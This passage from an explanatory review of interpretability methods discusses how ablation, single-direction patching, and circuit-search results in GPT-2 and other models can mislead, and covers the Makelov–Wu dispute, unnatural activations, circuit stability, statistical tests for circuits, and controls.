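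One way to do this is to remove the whole group and restore its members one at a time. With seven of the ten units from the first example removed, the margin is −0.1. Restoring any one of them raises it to 0.2 and corrects the answer, while restoring an irrelevant unit that was removed with them changes nothing. This separates small contributors from irrelevant units even when removing one unit at a time does not change the answer.

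Restoring units one at a time can also miss a unit that matters, because a unit that depends on other missing units will do nothing when restored alone. Removing that unit from the intact model would usually reveal its effect. A unit that has no effect in either test could still matter when some of the others are missing. For example, if a behaviour needs any two of three units, neither removing one unit nor restoring one alone will change it. Researchers can therefore show that a unit is irrelevant only in the combinations they have tested, and they should report which ones they tested.

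## Effects that an intervention creates

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and credit a unit that the model doesn't use, most simply by assuming that the model uses whatever information the unit carries. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a feature, such as which name comes first, from a unit's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the feature, but later units may not use it.

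A probe on a block of neurons can easily mislead. Each block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 activations, which an output matrix maps to a vector of 768 numbers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations therefore have no effect outside the block. The neurons still read from the residual stream, so their activations can reflect features that don't affect the block's output. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute other parts of that paper but give a similar warning, citing a 2023 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which activations that correlated strongly with a concept could have little or no effect on tasks that used it.

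Patching a direction that does not affect any later unit changes nothing, so patching is the usual safeguard. Makelov and colleagues showed that it can fail when a researcher patches only part of a unit's activation.

### Patching a single direction

Models often seem to represent a feature as a direction in activation space instead of as a single neuron. Researchers therefore patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, $h$ the activation on the current prompt and $h'$ the activation on its partner. Then

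$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v.$$

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0h_1 + 2h_2 + 1h_3 = x$. Only $h_3$ carries the signal to the output. Unit $h_1$ also equals $x$ but is disconnected because its output weight is 0. Unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

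Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run on 5:

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch gives the same output as patching the real route, $h_3$. The two runs differ along the halfway direction only because $h_1$ differs, but moving along that direction also changes $h_2$. The patch therefore turns a difference that has no effect on the output into a change that does.

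### A false route in the IOI task

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output as intended when patched. The patches came from sentences with the first two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch would make the model choose the wrong name.

They searched the residual stream after layer 8, where the S-inhibition heads have already written the position of the repeated name. They also searched layer 8's block of neurons, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but had no significant role in the published circuit.

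| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block of neurons | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the name movers' queries can't read it.)

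Patching the direction in the block removed almost half of the logit difference, while patching the whole block slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect depended on its disconnected part. The block's output normally differs little between the two name orders along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, but after the direction patch it differed strongly, with the sign reversed.

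When the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones, the search also found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. This suggests that the effect depends on the block's position in the network, not on its learned weights. By contrast, the direction in the residual stream closely matched the one that most affects the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

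In GPT-2 XL, the researchers found directions that changed how the model completed factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole block. They also showed that such patches are closely related to a method that edits facts by changing a block's weights. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the block stored the fact.

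### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues reject the label and argue that the test behind it would also reject a genuine direction. In the copying network, $h_3$ itself lies partly in the disconnected space, because changes of $-0.4$ in $h_2$ and $0.8$ in $h_3$ cancel at the output:

$$(0,0,1) = (0,-0.4,0.8) + (0,0.4,0.2).$$

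With only the second part, the patch moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$ loses 80% of its effect.

This calculation leaves the second part shorter than length 1, and Wu and colleagues note that the original experiments rescaled it. With rescaling, the patch moves the output all the way to 5, so $h_3$ passes, but the false direction also passes because its connected part points along $(0,2,1)$ too. Without rescaling, the false direction keeps 40% of its effect and $h_3$ only 20%. Either way, removing the disconnected part doesn't distinguish the true direction from the false one in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction in their example is artificial, because a change of coordinates can make the false direction look like the true one. Their case about GPT-2 therefore depends more on the whole-block patch and the random weights.

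Wu and colleagues also consider the IOI effect too small to count as a discovery. They compare the 4.2% of predictions reversed with success rates of about 85% in their own work on another model. They add that a percentage fall in logit difference can exaggerate an effect, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the logit difference by about 50%. In the IOI task, though, the usual logit difference is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% lowers the odds on the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1.

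Counting reversed predictions is also too strict a test for a unit that shares its function with other units. Wu and colleagues searched individual heads in layer 8 for a direction that carries the position, and none of the directions reversed any predictions, even in 8.6 and 8.10, two of the S-inhibition heads.

Their criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may do nothing more general than produce the other answer. The criticism doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which tested the direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

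Both groups think the model gets little or no information about name position from this block, but they disagree about what the direction in it represents. Wu and colleagues would regard such directions as evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues accept that the block could contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel, but consider this unlikely because similar directions exist in blocks with random weights, and the same explanation would have to apply to nearly every block between two communicating units. On either view, the patch shows only that the block could influence the answer, which doesn't establish that it normally does.

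### Activations the model never produces

The false patch in the copying network works by setting $h_2$ to 2, a value that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that an intervention can create unnatural activations even when each value on its own is normal.

Suppose a model's activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. The points $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates can produce points outside almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

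They also measured the problem in three common types of intervention: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and using a version of distributed alignment search. In each case, the altered activations differed from the natural ones more than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

An unusual activation created by an intervention isn't always harmful. If it differs from normal activations only in directions that later layers don't use, it doesn't affect a claim about the output. The danger is that it may produce the expected answer through a computation the model doesn't normally use.

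Grant and colleagues construct an example network that answers A if any of its three hidden neurons is active. Natural A inputs activate either the first neuron or the second, but never the third. Adding the average difference between A and B activations to those of two B inputs changes both answers to A, as intended. But for one of those inputs, the new answer comes entirely from the third neuron.

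Moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations removes the effect. But that mixture is halfway between the two natural cases, and the network never produces it, so this correction doesn't guarantee a natural state.

An unusual activation can also seem harmless on the tested prompts but cause problems on others. In an extended version of the example, an additional input of 0.8 makes the altered network switch to a third answer, while the unaltered network switches only if that input is above 1.25.

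To reduce these risks, Grant and colleagues train the search to keep altered activations close to natural ones. For each intervention, they take natural activations from inputs that already have the intended combination of features and average them to get a target, $h_{\text{target}}$. They then add a penalty for the altered activation's distance from that target:

$$\tfrac12\lVert h_{\text{patched}}-h_{\text{target}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(h_{\text{patched}},h_{\text{target}}).$$

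In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. In a simulated task, a version that used only the penalty reduced the average distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes not used in training. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller deviations reduce the risk but do not eliminate it, and the researchers have no general way to identify the harmful ones.

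### When repeated studies find different circuits

A finding can also reflect how a researcher ran the experiment. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reported that the IOI circuit's score changed with seemingly minor choices besides the replacement value. The published circuit had kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised the median score well above 100%. Ablating heads at every token position, instead of only at positions the circuit left out, lowered the score. Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

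The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a score of 98%, but dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Some individual IOI prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

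Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how variation in measured effects influences the search for a circuit. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching one connection often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its average. For a single connection, averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the effect. But gradient-based estimates often had a standard deviation larger than their average. The search also has to include or exclude each connection, so a small change in a borderline score can change the circuit.

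Méloux and colleagues created 100 new datasets by resampling the prompts with replacement, and repeated the circuit search on each. They then measured the overlap between pairs of circuits by dividing the number of shared connections by the number that appeared in either circuit. The average overlap across their models and tasks was 0.561, which means two equally large circuits would share about 72% of their connections. The overlap was 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts instead. They tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable.

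This measure treats all connections alike, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by connections that vary between circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues found such a core in 2026. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using sets of tokens that differed in how common they were in the training data. The circuits differed between sets, and even between repeated searches on the same set, but connections found with one set generally helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

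To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablation showed that six of these models used different units for the two rules, and the search found that their circuits differed in both structure and function. The main result is therefore good evidence that different circuits can reflect one mechanism. It doesn't rule out differences at particular token positions, differences within individual units, or accuracy differences smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points.

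A weakly acting unit that appears in one circuit may be optional, and one that is missing from it may still take part in the behaviour. Reporting how many repeated searches include the unit is more informative. Researchers should also test the exact connections they selected, because keeping every outgoing connection from each selected unit raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments.

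### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict tests of a circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the whole model should outperform each other on about equal numbers of prompts.
- Independence: once the researcher removes the circuit, the remaining network's performance should be statistically independent of the original model's.
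- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one.

To get examples of irrelevant connections for the third test, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the connections it introduced and record how much performance changes. They repeat this to learn how large a change to expect from a connection that doesn't matter. They then remove each original connection and compare the resulting change with those from the random paths, correcting for the number of connections tested.

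Two circuits that programmers had built into models passed all three tests. An induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed none, but the researchers emphasise that the circuits found in trained models were far from random.

Shi and colleagues' equivalence test measures how often the circuit does worse, not by how much, so a circuit that is very slightly worse on every prompt fails. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data don't show a violation, so both tests are easier to pass with fewer prompts. The minimality test is the most relevant of the three to a weakly acting unit, but it assumes that the added paths are irrelevant. It can also reject a connection that has a backup, because it removes one connection at a time.

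### Controls for a weakly acting unit

The false direction in GPT-2 small is useful for judging controls because it passed some of them, including a test on held-out prompts. That test rules out overfitting to particular names or sentences, which Makelov and colleagues found could happen when they trained their search on only a few names. But the direction that worked on new names and templates was still misleading, because unnatural activations can have a consistent effect on every template.

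As in ablation studies, comparing the unit with matched random units rules out the possibility that any similar disturbance would have had the same effect. If the researchers searched for the unit, they should also repeat the search where it ought to find nothing, because an optimised direction will usually beat random directions even in an irrelevant block. Searching in a block with random weights was a better comparison and exposed the problem.

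Keeping activations within their natural range rules out effects that arise only because the intervention activated an unused route. Individually normal values can form an abnormal combination, so researchers should compare whole activations with natural ones, and check whether the patch activates later units in ways that ordinary prompts don't. Taking a head's entire output from another real sentence keeps that output natural, but it may not match the rest of the residual stream.

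Reporting results for each prompt shows whether an average depends on a few extreme cases or hides effects of opposite sign. It can also expose some false hypotheses that pass causal scrubbing because their errors cancel.

If different interventions agree, the effect is not an artefact of one method. The direction in layer 8's block fails this check, because patching it and patching the whole block had opposite effects. Some disagreement is expected, so researchers should work out in advance what each intervention ought to show. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that denoising barely detects the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, whose importance depends on other heads also being active.

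Finally, researchers can predict which later unit will change, and how, before running the experiment. This guards against mistaking general damage for a specific effect and against explanations fitted to the result afterwards. For the S-inhibition heads, they would predict that reversing the position signal moves the name movers' attention from "Mary" to "John". The false direction also acts on the name movers, so it could pass this test too. The prediction should therefore also cover the unit's ordinary output. If the name movers normally relied on the block in layer 8 for the position of the repeated name, replacing the block's whole output with its output on a sentence with the opposite name order should have lowered the logit difference.
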